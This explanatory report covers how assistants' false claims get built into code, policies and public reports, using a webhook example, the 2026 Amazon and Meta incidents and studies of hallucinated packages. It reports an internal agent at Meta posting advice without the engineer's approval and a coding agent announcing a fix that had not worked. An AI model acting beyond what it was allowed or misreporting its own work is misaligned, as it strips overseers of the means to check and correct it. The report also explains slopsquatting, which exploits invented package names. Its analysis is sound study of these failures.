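# When an AI assistant's factual claim becomes part of a system's design

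## How an assistant's answer becomes part of a system

People who build things often use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to look up facts in the middle of a job. A developer might ask how an outside service behaves, or a finance clerk might ask which tax rate applies to an invoice. Within a few minutes, they turn the answer into a line of code or a number in a spreadsheet. Colleagues who later work with that code or number have no particular reason to think of it as an assistant's claim, so if it is wrong, they will find out some way other than by checking the assistant's answer.

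### The basic terms

A *claim* is a statement of fact by an assistant that can be true or false, such as "this service sends each message once". Advice is not a claim, though it nearly always depends on one or two. Most claims in a working day can be wrong without breaking anything, such as the release year of a programming language. A *load-bearing claim* is one that other parts of a system depend on, so that if it is false, they fail or somebody has to rebuild them. Whether a claim is load-bearing has little to do with how important it sounded at the time, and a good deal can depend on a casual "yes".

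An assistant's claims get into a system through artifacts. An *artifact* is anything that outlasts the conversation and that others use, such as code, a configuration file, a spreadsheet, a policy, or a file of instructions for another AI model.

An *agent* is a model that can act through tools as well as answer, for example by editing files and running commands. When an agent acts on a false premise, the consequences can follow very quickly. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete and erased the site and a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote afterwards that letting the agent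 both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

Two kinds of label can accompany a claim. A *provenance record* is data attached to an artifact to identify who or what produced it, when, and from what. An *uncertainty marker* is a word, number or other label that indicates how likely a claim is to be true, or whether anyone has checked it. A dated comment above a line of code, with a link to the page the developer relied on, is a simple provenance record. The word "probably" is an uncertainty marker, but it rarely gets carried over into code, since a program runs the same way whether its author was certain or guessing.

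### A payment notice that arrives twice

A hypothetical company sells prepaid credit online. Customers pay through an outside payment provider, and the company keeps a balance for each of them. When a payment goes through, the provider's system sends the company's server an automatic message called a webhook. Stripe, a large payment company, says typical occasions for a webhook include a bank confirming a payment, a customer disputing a charge and a recurring payment succeeding.

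The company's developer asks an assistant whether the provider sends each payment notice exactly once. The assistant answers, "Yes, the provider normally sends one notice for each completed payment." The developer then writes a function that adds the amount to the customer's balance whenever a notice arrives.

The answer is false, and the reason isn't specific to this provider. To ensure delivery, a sender waits for a confirmation. If the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the sender cannot determine whether the notice was lost or only the confirmation. It can resend the notice and risk a duplicate, or not resend it and risk that a customer who has paid never gets the credit. Senders usually resend. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, warns developers that they may receive the same webhook more than once, for example after a timeout or a retry. It advises them to make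 their processing idempotent, which means that running it twice has the same result as running it once. The credit company could do this with a few lines of code that store the identifier of every notice the function has handled and ignore any notice whose identifier is already stored.

Assistants sometimes get this question right. In *Mutiple webhooks called payments.updated*, a thread on the payment company Square's developer forum, an AI assistant correctly told a developer that duplicates can occur. People also make mistakes with duplicates without any AI. In *Handling duplicate events from Stripe in your webhook endpoint*, a developer admits that the code didn't account for repeated calls, even though Stripe's documentation warned of them. A duplicate there could email a customer the same photo more than once, which looked sloppy but did little harm, whereas a duplicate in the credit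 company's function creates money.

Most programmers would call the missing check a bug, but it helps to distinguish false claims from coding bugs. With a coding bug, the program does something other than what its author meant, as when the developer means to add €30 and the program adds €300. The credit function does exactly what the developer intended, and the company loses money because the provider behaves differently from what the developer believed. If the developer had never asked, and the assistant had simply written the function without a duplicate check, the same belief would have entered as an implicit assumption, a choice that the request did not state but that the artifact relies on. Tests and code review mostly compare a program with its author's intention, and here the two agree. The evidence against the claim is in the provider's documentation, or in how its servers behave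 when something goes wrong.

David Loker, who heads AI at the code-review company CodeRabbit, gave Nolan a real example. An assistant had produced code that looked valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the company's own system. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database. The story serves CodeRabbit's commercial interest, and Loker gave no details that an outsider could check.

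### What gets lost on the way

While the conversation is still open, the screen shows everything a sceptic would need to question the answer. The user asked about "exactly once", but the answer said "normally", which doesn't mean the same thing. The screen also shows the date and that a model wrote the answer. Anyone who noticed the mismatch could settle it in five minutes with the provider's documentation.

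The function the developer writes doesn't record the question or the assistant's wording, so the word "once" appears nowhere in it. The only trace of the claim is a missing duplicate check, which nobody can search the codebase for. The chat may still exist in the developer's account, but nothing in the code links to it.

The doubt disappears at the same moment, and testing then makes things slightly worse. The developer writes a test that sends one notice and confirms that the balance rises by the right amount. The test passes, and will keep passing, because the developer based it on the same belief. A colleague who reviews the change compares the function with its description, "credit the customer when a payment notice arrives", and finds that they match. The passing test and the approval both look like evidence about the provider, although neither is.

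The code's history shows when the developer saved the function, but not how old the assistant's information was. In this example the answer was wrong from the start. If it had once been right and later gone out of date, the code would look exactly the same, and someone reading it two years later could not tell which had happened.

The accounts team comes last. It works with balances and has never seen the function. It writes rules under which the company pays out any remaining balance when a customer closes an account, and automatically refunds small balances after a year without activity. The team treats a balance as what the company owes a customer. Nobody on the team knows that "exactly once" was ever in question, so they can't ask how sure the developer was about it.

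Suppose the company receives 20,000 notices a month, one in 500 arrives twice, and the average payment is €30. The function then creates 40 false credits a month, worth €1,200. After six months there are 240, worth €7,200, spread across balances that otherwise look normal. The company's response will depend on when it discovers the error.

| When the company learns the truth | What it has to do |
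|---|---|
| During the conversation | Read the provider's documentation |
| After the developer has written the function | Add the duplicate check, and a test that sends the same notice twice |
| After six months of use | The same, and compare every balance with the provider's own list of payments |
| After the refund rules have taken effect | All of the above, then trace the refunds that paid out false credit, decide whether to ask customers for the money back, correct the accounts and revise the rules |

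Part of the rise comes from accumulation, since more things depend on the claim each month. The distance between the error and its first symptom adds to it. That symptom will probably be a refund total that doesn't match the company's receipts, noticed in the accounts department, whose staff would have to work back through the rules and the balances to a function they can't read. By then, the company can't repair some of the damage on its own. A developer can correct a balance in a database, but a refund that has reached a customer's bank account comes back only if the customer cooperates.

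There is little data on how much work it takes to correct these errors. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly in which nearly 30 percent of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. This is a vendor's survey of people's impressions, and it does not separate false claims from ordinary bugs, or errors that engineers caught in the first hour from errors that had been in use for months.

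### Amazon, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an outage that prevented some customers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. The tracking site Downdetector counted more than 22,000 reports. The *Financial Times* then reported, from internal briefs and emails, that Amazon was holding a mandatory meeting on 10 March about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault affected a large part of the system. According to the newspaper, the briefing listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

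Amazon replied with a public correction on 11 March, according to Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). The company said that the outages were unrelated and that the meeting was a routine weekly review. It said only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, and held that "the cause was unrelated to AI". It said it had since updated its internal guidance.

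The press reports disputed by Amazon go further. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites the *Financial Times*, which counted four severe incidents in one week, one of them lasting six hours. The newspaper also saw two versions of the internal document and found that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting. Roytburg also cites CNBC, which obtained a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge. Treadwell wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully in place, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

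NDTV repeats figures that *Business Insider* took from internal documents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. The incident, which Amazon's AI tool Q had partly triggered, also produced about 1.6 million errors. On 5 March, Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone released a change without the formal documentation and approval process. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI tools, and *Business Insider* is right about Q, it is fairly safe to infer that the 2 March incident is the one involving the wiki. The larger loss, on 5 March, would then have had nothing to do with an assistant's advice.

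Amazon also denies a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* includes both that denial and reports of three months of stricter review for about 335 critical systems. The denial and the reports of stricter review may well both be accurate, since the review applies to every critical change, whether or not AI was used.

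Much of the dispute is about whether AI wrote the code, which matters less than it seems to for understanding how false claims get into systems. By Amazon's own account, a person made the change based on a false belief that came from a tool, so a company that counted only failures in AI-written code would not have recorded this one. Quinn, a regular critic of Amazon's cloud business, argues that Amazon's defence itself describes bad advice breaking production because there were too few safeguards. In Amazon's favour, the wiki was out of date before any model processed it, and an engineer who had opened the page directly might have made the same mistake. But wiki pages often show when they were last edited, and a person who receives a conclusion drawn from the page may not see that date. Amazon has not disclosed whether the tool showed its source.

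### Meta, March 2026

The Meta incident took place within days of Amazon's. The Information broke the story from internal communications and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question followed the agent's advice, and engineers gained access to systems they had no permission to see. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that company and user data were exposed for almost two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

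Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the employee knew the reply came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own response in the thread. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also reports that the post was labeled as AI-generated. Clayton said the agent took no technical action beyond posting an answer, which, in The Verge's paraphrase, a human could also have done. Clayton added that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. The Verge's reporter countered that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it.

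Labels are an obvious remedy, and this reply had one. The label identified the source of the advice but didn't indicate whether anyone had checked it or how likely it was to be right. In the terms above, the reply had a rudimentary provenance record and, as far as anyone has reported, no uncertainty marker. Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no special access to cause a breach: "It just needed a human to trust its output". The advice was probably not the only cause, since Engadget notes that Meta's internal report mentioned additional, unspecified issues behind the breach.

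Nearly all of the many accounts of the Meta incident are based on The Information's documents and Clayton's statements. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* relies on a single article and presents every detail as an allegation. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) consists largely of text that a model generated from press coverage. It refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", after an open-source agent platform, but Clayton had said only that the agent was similar to OpenClaw. The qualifier was lost in the retelling, much as "normally" was left out of the credit function.

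Both companies concede that an employee acted on something wrong that an AI tool had produced, and that a serious incident followed. Amazon's concession is more believable because it came in a statement meant to play down the role of AI. Neither company has published the advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was false, true but missing a condition, or a good answer to a slightly different question. Nor has either disclosed how often its engineers follow such advice without trouble, or how often advice from colleagues goes wrong. Clayton's remark about humans is surely true of any single reply, but without those rates no one can use it to compare AI advice with advice from colleagues. Both failures were also easy to notice, since shoppers were stuck at the checkout and Meta had a security alert. A function that credits one payment in 500 twice sets off no alarm, so such errors are probably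 much more common in practice than in the news.

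## Finding the claims that a system depends on

When a false claim causes failures that nobody notices, someone has to look for it. The claim may have left no text to search for, as in the prepaid-credit company's function, but people can still list what must be true for an artifact to work. This usually gets harder with time because less context is available. While the assistant is writing, the request and the answer are both on the screen. A reviewer has the finished change and perhaps a short description. Someone who inherits a system after two years may have only the artifact.

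### Where claims hide

One question works in most places: what has to be true outside this file for this line to be right?

| Place | What might stand there | Claim behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | A limit of 100 requests a minute | The outside service accepts that many |
| Data formats | A division by 100 | The provider states amounts in cents |
| Retry and error rules | "After a timeout, send the order again" | An order that timed out had no effect |
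| Access settings | A "read-only" role for a contractor | The role doesn't allow exports |
| Agent instructions | Permission to reset the test database | Nothing else uses that database |
| Spreadsheet formulas | Every invoice multiplied by 1.2 | One tax rate applies to all of them |
| Policies | "Delete job applications after six months" | No law requires the company to keep them longer |
| Reports | A dated sentence about an earlier event | The event took place |

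The question works less well for finding omissions, such as the missing duplicate check. For those, it helps to start from outside inputs, such as messages, files and people's entries, and ask what the artifact does if one is missing, late, repeated, out of order or in a different form. Asking about repeated inputs would have quickly exposed the payment problem.

### Listing assumptions while the assistant writes

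*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists the implicit assumptions in code written by a language model. Wu counts an assumption as implicit if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and at least one alternative would also have satisfied the request but produced meaningfully different code. Two versions of the code are meaningfully different if they behave differently on at least one input that the request doesn't rule out.

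Very short programs can contain several such assumptions. When Wu asked for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote a seven-line function with three behaviors that the request didn't specify. It returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair that fits, and returns an empty list if no pair does.

Wu sorts assumptions into six categories:

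- input validation: what the code expects of the data it receives
- data format: the form of what it returns
- error policy: how it signals a failure
- persistence: where it stores data, if anywhere
- performance: how it trades speed against memory
- security: how it protects passwords, access and the like

To extract the assumptions, the tool gives a model the request and the finished code. The model lists every design decision that the request didn't require and names a realistic alternative to each. It then turns the list into records with a category, description, reason, alternatives, confidence between 0 and 1, and severity. Wu presents the list as part of writing the code, but the procedure takes finished code as its input, so a reviewer could run it a week later. The reviewer would still need the original request, because assumptions are defined by comparing the code with the request.

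Next, the tool links each assumption to the lines of code that implement it. It breaks the program into grammatical parts, such as assignments, function calls and error handlers, and considers only the kinds that suit the assumption's category. It keeps the parts that share a keyword with the assumption's description, then narrows the result to the smallest stretch of code it can. On 109 assumptions that people had checked, it found the right region 56.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than plain keyword matching (60.6 percent), though its regions fitted more tightly on average. Letting a model choose the region raised the figure to 64.2 percent. An assumption that consists of a missing check has no lines of its own, so any such method can at best point to where the check should have been.

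The links are meant to let a developer change one assumption without disturbing the rest. Suppose the code scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break, and the developer selects the stronger bcrypt. The model rewrites only the linked regions and is given five lines of context on either side. Across the benchmark, this changed less than half as much text as rewriting the whole function, and about a fifth less than asking a model to edit the full program in place. But only 83.3 percent of the revised programs compiled, compared with all of those from the other methods. Most failures occurred because changing one assumption broke code linked to another. The switch to bcrypt, for instance, could break the lines that handled a wrong password. Wu didn't test whether the programs that compiled worked correctly, so for now a developer who revises one assumption should recheck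 the neighbouring ones.

### How many assumptions the tool finds

The benchmark has 180 short Python tasks with 676 assumptions, at least two per task and 3.8 on average. Wu wrote 30 of the tasks, and the other 150 come from two public collections of programming exercises. GPT-4o produced the reference list of assumptions. Two developers, one of them an author of the paper, checked the list only for Wu's 30 tasks. They rejected two of the 111 entries for those tasks, which is reassuring about the entries on the list but is little evidence of whether GPT-4o left any out.

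Wu reports the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's proposals that match the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the tool finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. The best combination of freely available models had a precision of 0.810 and a recall of 0.823, for an F1 of 0.816. It made 689 proposals, of which roughly 560 matched, and missed about 120 of the 676 assumptions on the reference list.

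That result is less impressive than it seems, because a proposal counted as a match if it had the right category, even if it named the wrong decision. Input validation, data format, error policy and performance each occur in at least three-quarters of the tasks. Given Wu's frequencies, a program that proposed one assumption of each kind for every task, without reading any code, would match about 570 of its 720 proposals and have an F1 of about 0.82.

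The stricter score, which also requires the description to name the same decision as the reference, is the better guide. By that measure, the best combination of free models drops to 0.66. GPT-4o reached 0.81, but it was compared with a list it had written itself. A simple program that read only the comments and built-in documentation in the code scored 0.08, so the models seldom write these decisions down unless asked. All the models Wu tested date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

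The averages also give little weight to the categories where mistakes do the most harm. Only eight of the 676 assumptions concern persistence and five concern security, and all 13 come from the tasks that Wu wrote. A tool could miss every one of them and its average score would barely drop. But a program that stores passwords with MD5 passes all its functional tests and leaves every user exposed. The models also made the opposite mistake and listed protections the code didn't have, such as login tokens that expire after an hour. A developer would be worse off trusting such a list than having no list at all.

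Most of what the tool finds are design choices rather than claims about the outside world. A developer may decide that a function returns an empty list when it finds nothing, and that decision can be inconvenient but not false. The belief behind the credit function meets all three of Wu's conditions, so the definition covers it, but the tool's remedy is to pick another option, and a developer can't pick whether a payment provider repeats its notices. Assumptions about input are the closest to claims, since they concern what other people and programs will send. A team that uses such a list therefore has to separate the items that could be false from those it might prefer to do differently. Wu's functions average 11 lines and are mostly textbook exercises, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model would spot a claim about somebody else's service.

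### Having the model ask first

A model could instead ask about what the request leaves open before it writes anything. According to Wu's summary of research on this, models given inconsistent, ambiguous or incomplete requirements in the HumanEvalComm benchmark usually wrote code without asking. ClarifyGPT detects ambiguous requests by checking code consistency, then asks the user targeted questions. ClarifyCoder trains models to prefer asking a question to giving an answer.

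Wu objects that such questions concern what might matter, whereas a list drawn from the code shows what the model decided. In a preliminary test on the 30 new tasks, prompting for clarifying questions recovered fewer of the assumptions (F1 of 0.37) than the extraction prompt did (0.59). That comparison is a little unfair to questions, because a good question can settle a matter before it becomes an assumption on the list. The more serious limit is that the user has to answer the questions. Users know what they want, so questions suit design choices, but users may not know the facts a system depends on. The developer at the credit company didn't know whether the provider repeats notices, and had gone to the assistant to find out.

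In practice, coding agents rarely ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects nearly 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on more than 700 public projects. It was first released in April 2026, and its current figures run to September. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, whether it wrote all of the code that the developer kept or none of it. Across all the agents, questions were more common when the user wanted new or changed code (6.8 percent of turns) than when the user wanted an explanation or tests (2.7 percent). An earlier study by Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask considerably more often. The *SWE-chat* rate appears to count uses of a built-in question tool, so it may leave out questions typed as ordinary text. It is also not known how many turns needed a question.

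Users pushed back after about 46 percent of their prompts to Claude Code, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Baumann and colleagues conclude that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that errors are typically found only when users inspect the output. These conclusions are reasonable, but the study didn't measure either one directly. The researchers didn't count hedged statements, and their definition of pushback includes users who changed their minds. They also labeled the prompts with a small model, which agreed with people on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 cases.

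The study's examples are all errors that a user could see. In one session, the agent announced a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing. In another, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting without checking its assumptions. A screenshot would not reveal a bug that will count one payment in 500 twice next month. The sample also probably makes the agents look better than they are, because developers who abandoned an agent's work often left no record of the session.

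### During review

A reviewer should first ask for the original request, if it still exists, and compare the change with that rather than with the tidy description written afterwards. An extraction prompt like Wu's can then produce a first list of assumptions. Wu argues that missing an assumption in review is worse than listing a spurious one, which a developer can quickly reject. That holds for ten lines of code, but at 3.8 assumptions for every 11 lines or so, a 500-line change would contain well over 150, and reviewers who have to reject most of a list that long will soon stop reading it.

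It's probably better for a reviewer to leave the design choices to the author and have the model list only statements about things outside the change: other services, other teams' data, laws, prices, and what users will do. Each item should come with the line that depends on it, or the place where a check is missing. The reviewer then goes through the incoming messages and files separately, since Wu's error analysis suggests that models are weakest where no word in the code signals the assumption. For example, the tool missed a persistence assumption involving an empty container called "users". The only sign that the program would lose its users on restart was that no code saved the container.

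### In a system that is already running

With the request gone, nobody can apply Wu's definition directly, so the team has to start from the system's edges. It can list every outside service, data source, software package and legal rule that the system touches, and ask what would have to change if each one behaved differently. It can also start from actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and grants of access, and work backwards. At the credit company, working backwards leads from the refund rules to the provider and involves two departments, so the accounts team has to take part.

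Instruction files for agents are worth checking early. A skill file is a text file of instructions that an agent loads and follows, so a false line in one takes effect each time the agent loads the file. In the data from Baumann and colleagues, the agent used a skill in 28 percent of Claude Code sessions.

An assistant can draft the inventory, and developers already use agents this way. Explaining existing code or behaviour was the most common specific request in the *SWE-chat* sessions, at 18.2 percent of prompts. But if the assistant reports that a function handles duplicates, that claim also belongs on the list until somebody has checked it.

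### Reports and public decisions

The claims in a written report are easy to see, but there are so many that it is hard to pick out the ones a decision depends on. A sentence from an AI search also looks the same as one from a witness. Two cases from 2025 show how differently errors from AI searches can affect a decision.

Deloitte Australia charged the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about A$440,000 for a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a tool based on GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations were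 unchanged. If so, no decision depended on the false claims, and the invented references mainly made the findings look better supported than they were.

In the other case, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on conditions for large events, decided on 16 October 2025 that Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters should not attend the club's football match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended this. For another meeting on 24 October, the force supplied a written report that said Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), then chief inspector of constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that a police interviewee said the reference came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. The chief constable had told Parliament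 that the force didn't use AI, and had to correct himself.

The invented match appeared in writing only after the group had made its decision, so the report can't have caused the original ban. Cooke believes that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation, but offers no evidence about the match in particular. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) traces part of an earlier police letter, from 10 October, six days before the decision, to an AI search. The letter described disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in 2024, and the committee identifies the force's assessment of those events as the "tipping point" for excluding the fans. The committee doesn't specify which sentences came from the search, and Cooke found that the police didn't repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group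 on 16 October. False claims from AI may well have contributed to the ban, but their effect can't be separated from that of the force's own exaggerations.

The group's chair called the 24 October meeting a "wholly fresh consideration", and the fans stayed excluded. The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, wrote in August 2026 that the report for that meeting "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". Given Cooke's dates, that can only be true of the second consideration. At the time, the IOPC was still investigating five people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

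A list of the report's factual statements, with a source beside each, would have exposed the false claim about the match in minutes. It would have exposed human errors too. Cooke lists eight inaccurate statements from the report and attributes only the one about the match to Copilot. Another inaccurate statement said that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Some of the report's material had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, whose commander took no part in preparing it.

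The inspectorate's final report, published in September 2026, recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare any use of AI and always have a person verify the results (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026). Verification would have stopped the invented match, but a declaration might not have, because the Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers didn't at first know about it.

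### The claims behind the credit function

At the prepaid-credit company, asking the same questions reveals at least nine claims, but the assistant stated only the first. The decision to credit customers immediately rather than overnight is not on the list because it is a design choice.

| Claim | Where it sits | Question that turns it up |
|---|---|---|
| The provider sends each payment notice once | No check for duplicates | What if the same notice comes twice? |
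| A notice arrives for every completed payment | No routine that looks for missing payments | What if a notice never comes? |
| Every message to this address comes from the provider | No check of the sender | Who else could send one? |
| A notice always means that a customer has paid | The function adds credit for any notice | What else does the provider send notices about? |
| The amount is in euros | The line that adds it to the balance | Which currency and unit does the provider use? |
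| The customer number in the notice is the company's own | The line that looks up the balance | Who assigns that number? |
| A completed payment stays completed | No rule for disputed payments | Can the bank take the money back? |
| A balance is what the company owes the customer | The rules for closed accounts and refunds | What has to be true before the company pays it out? |
| The company may refund a small balance after a year without asking | The refund rule | Which contract or law allows it? |

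## Deciding which claims to check

Most developers wouldn't stop to look up all nine claims behind one short function, and a whole system can depend on hundreds. Whether a claim is worth checking depends on how often claims of that kind are false, how likely a check is to catch the error, and how much more harm the error does if it is found later. Most of the measurements concern how often claims are false.

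### What a hallucination rate means

Testers often publish a single "hallucination rate" for a model, which is easy to misread as the share of its claims that are false. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 difficult questions from six fields, including law and software engineering, to 36 models. They defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. GPT-5 answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. That rate applies only to the other 61 percent of questions, so GPT-5 got about half of all the questions wrong.

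The misreading gets worse with current models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a net score of 67. If the net score is still the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong, and its hallucination rate is nearly 60 percent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4 percent, and the much smaller LFM3-1.7B is close behind with 8 percent. A model can get a low rate by declining most of what it doesn't know, however little it knows. A developer who already has an answer from Fable 5.2 needs to know the share of its answers that are wrong, which is about 12 or 13 percent on questions that the testers selected to be hard and that it answered without web search.

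### Package names

Claims about package names are the best measured, because a registry either lists a name or doesn't. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to rule out package hallucinations in installation commands. Its tool stops a model from completing such a command with an unlisted name. Most developers don't have a tool like that, so it matters how often models invent names.

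Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave 39,969 programming prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. About half of the prompts came from the question site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. The models produced 199,840 responses in April 2026. In November, Churilov looked up the suspicious package names in the live registries for Python (PyPI) and JavaScript (npm), using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented only if no such package had existed when the model produced it. Many Python packages have one name for installing and another for importing, so Churilov also excluded import statements that correctly used the import name.

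Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages that the models mentioned did not exist.

| Model | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | All mentions | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
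| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini is worst by one measure and best by the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts. The rate per mention is the relevant one for someone looking at a specific package name.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These make up under 5 percent of the 2,282 distinct invented names but, by Churilov's counts, about 42 percent of all mentions of invented names. This repetition helps attackers, who can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. Within roughly six months, real packages had appeared under 25 of the invented names (about 1 percent), and at least one of those packages was malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

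Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. People registered the published names no more often than comparable unpublished ones. The groups were small, though, so the comparison could have detected only a rise from 1 percent to about 10 percent or more.

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues ran the same prompts on 16 older models and found average rates of 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open-source ones. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 percent. None of Churilov's five newer models has a lower rate, but DeepSeek's open model now does about as well as the commercial ones. Papers still quote Spracklen's overall figure of 19.7 percent, which is about four times too high for the models Churilov tested. Churilov's own rates may be slightly too low for new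 questions, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and could be in the models' training data. His rates also don't cover agents that can search the web.

### Versions of real packages

A package can exist and still be a poor choice. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they picked a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46 percent of cases, compared with 1.64 percent for people. Most of these vulnerabilities could have been avoided by choosing a patched version, which was available at the time for 86.58 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices and 83.31 percent of the people's. Outdated version numbers from training data may explain some of the agents' errors, but the study didn't investigate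 causes.

The gap between agents and people is weaker evidence of a difference in skill than it appears, because the people were probably doing more bulk maintenance. They made nearly 10 dependency changes per proposed code change, compared with about 1.6 for the agents. Bulk maintenance would also help to explain why the people's changes fixed 1,975 vulnerabilities and introduced 659, while the agents' fixed 826 and introduced 924. Singla and colleagues treat the human figures only as context.

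### Functions, settings and laws

Assistants get details inside real packages wrong too. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 programming questions, each with two follow-ups, and marked a response wrong if it contained an invented package, function or argument. Claude Opus 4.5 got 25.7 percent of responses wrong, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning got 32.2 percent wrong. With web search, GPT-5.2's rate halved to 15.8 percent, but Opus's rose slightly to 29.0 percent. Invented functions and arguments outnumbered invented packages. The researchers suspect this is because function names appear all over the web, while details of how a function behaves typically appear only in full source texts.

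*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) found nonexistent library features in 8.1 to 40 percent of responses, mostly from older or small models. Both studies count whole responses, which can contain dozens of function calls, so the rate per claim is much lower. Neither tests claims about how an outside service behaves. A wrong claim of that kind can lead a program to credit a customer twice, even if every function it calls exists and receives valid arguments.

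Functions also change after a model's training has ended. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 such changes in popular Python libraries and asked 11 models to write code that used them. Every prompt described the change. Of the programs that adopted the change, 42.55 percent ran when the models had only the description, and 66.36 percent ran when they also had the full documentation. The models were small or old, so current ones would probably score higher. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which models used deprecated functions 25 to 38 percent of the time. Deprecated functions are ones that a library's maintainers advise against using and may remove.

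Deprecated functions often still work, so running the code doesn't reveal them. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), a model moved programs to a new environment. With one method of adapting the model, 80.49 percent of the programs passed if deprecated functions counted as correct, and 50 percent if they didn't.

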